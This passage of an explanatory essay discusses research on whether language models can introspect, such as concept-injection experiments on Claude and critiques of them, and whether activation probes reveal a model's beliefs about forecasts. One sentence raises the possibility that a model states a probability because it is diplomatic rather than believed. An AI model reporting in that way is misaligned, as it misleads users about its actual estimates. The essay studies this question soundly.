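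In another experiment, closer to the user's question, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and Claude called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier states when it reports whether it meant something, so asking "Did you mean 30%?" has some value. But a model could mean to write "30%" because it is the diplomatic answer, without believing it.

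Later work has confirmed the detection but disputed what it means. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false positives. Detection was strongest when the model answered as its usual assistant character, which they attribute largely to post-training. In an experiment by Godet that the paper cites, a model did better than chance without giving yes-or-no answers, so detection can't be only a result of injections making a model more likely to say yes.

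Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which an unusual prompt, rather than a change to the model's activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models still often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish injections from unusual prompts.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in which models had to predict how strongly they held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contained evidence for Rome. The experiment measured this strength from the models' own activations and sorted it into three levels. Llama 3 70B predicted the right level 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained a probe to make the same prediction from only the input codes for two names, such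 as "France" and "Rome", without access to later processing. The probe was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. A chatbot that says it is fairly confident may therefore be judging how confident anyone would be on such a subject.

Poor introspection mainly undermines the follow-up question and does less damage to the forced answer. Singh and colleagues mention a view, defended by the philosopher Alex Byrne, that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Someone who asks herself if she believes it will rain, for example, thinks about the clouds. A model could similarly give a sincere answer of 30% by considering the tram line, even if it could not inspect its own states.

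### Why a probe is not a direct view of belief

A probe needs labels or some substitute for them, and someone has to interpret its output. Both requirements are hard to meet for a forecast. Researchers could train a probe on old forecasting questions, using the outcomes as labels, and apply it to the tram line forecast. If the probe gives 22% where the model's written answer is 30%, the 22% might be a better forecast without being what the model believes.

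Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. He believes his tips and buys shares based on them, while his nephew makes accurate forecasts by reversing them. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but are the opposite of what the uncle believes. In the same way, a probe could learn that the model is too optimistic about building projects and correct for it. To show that the 22% was the model's own estimate, researchers would have to alter the internal state behind it, as in the umbrella example.

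People who favour examining internal states can fairly reply that written answers also need interpretation, and that text alone doesn't allow experiments like the one with "bread". For questions about settled facts, the UnifiedQA result suggests that a probe can sometimes be right when the model's forced answer is wrong.

The case for probes is much weaker for forecasts. The most capable models' stated probabilities are already fairly good measures of the latent belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from many answers, at least when the model reasons first. To add anything, a probe would have to predict the model's decisions better than the stated probability does. Most people who ask a chatbot for a probability also can't access its activations, because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their strongest models.
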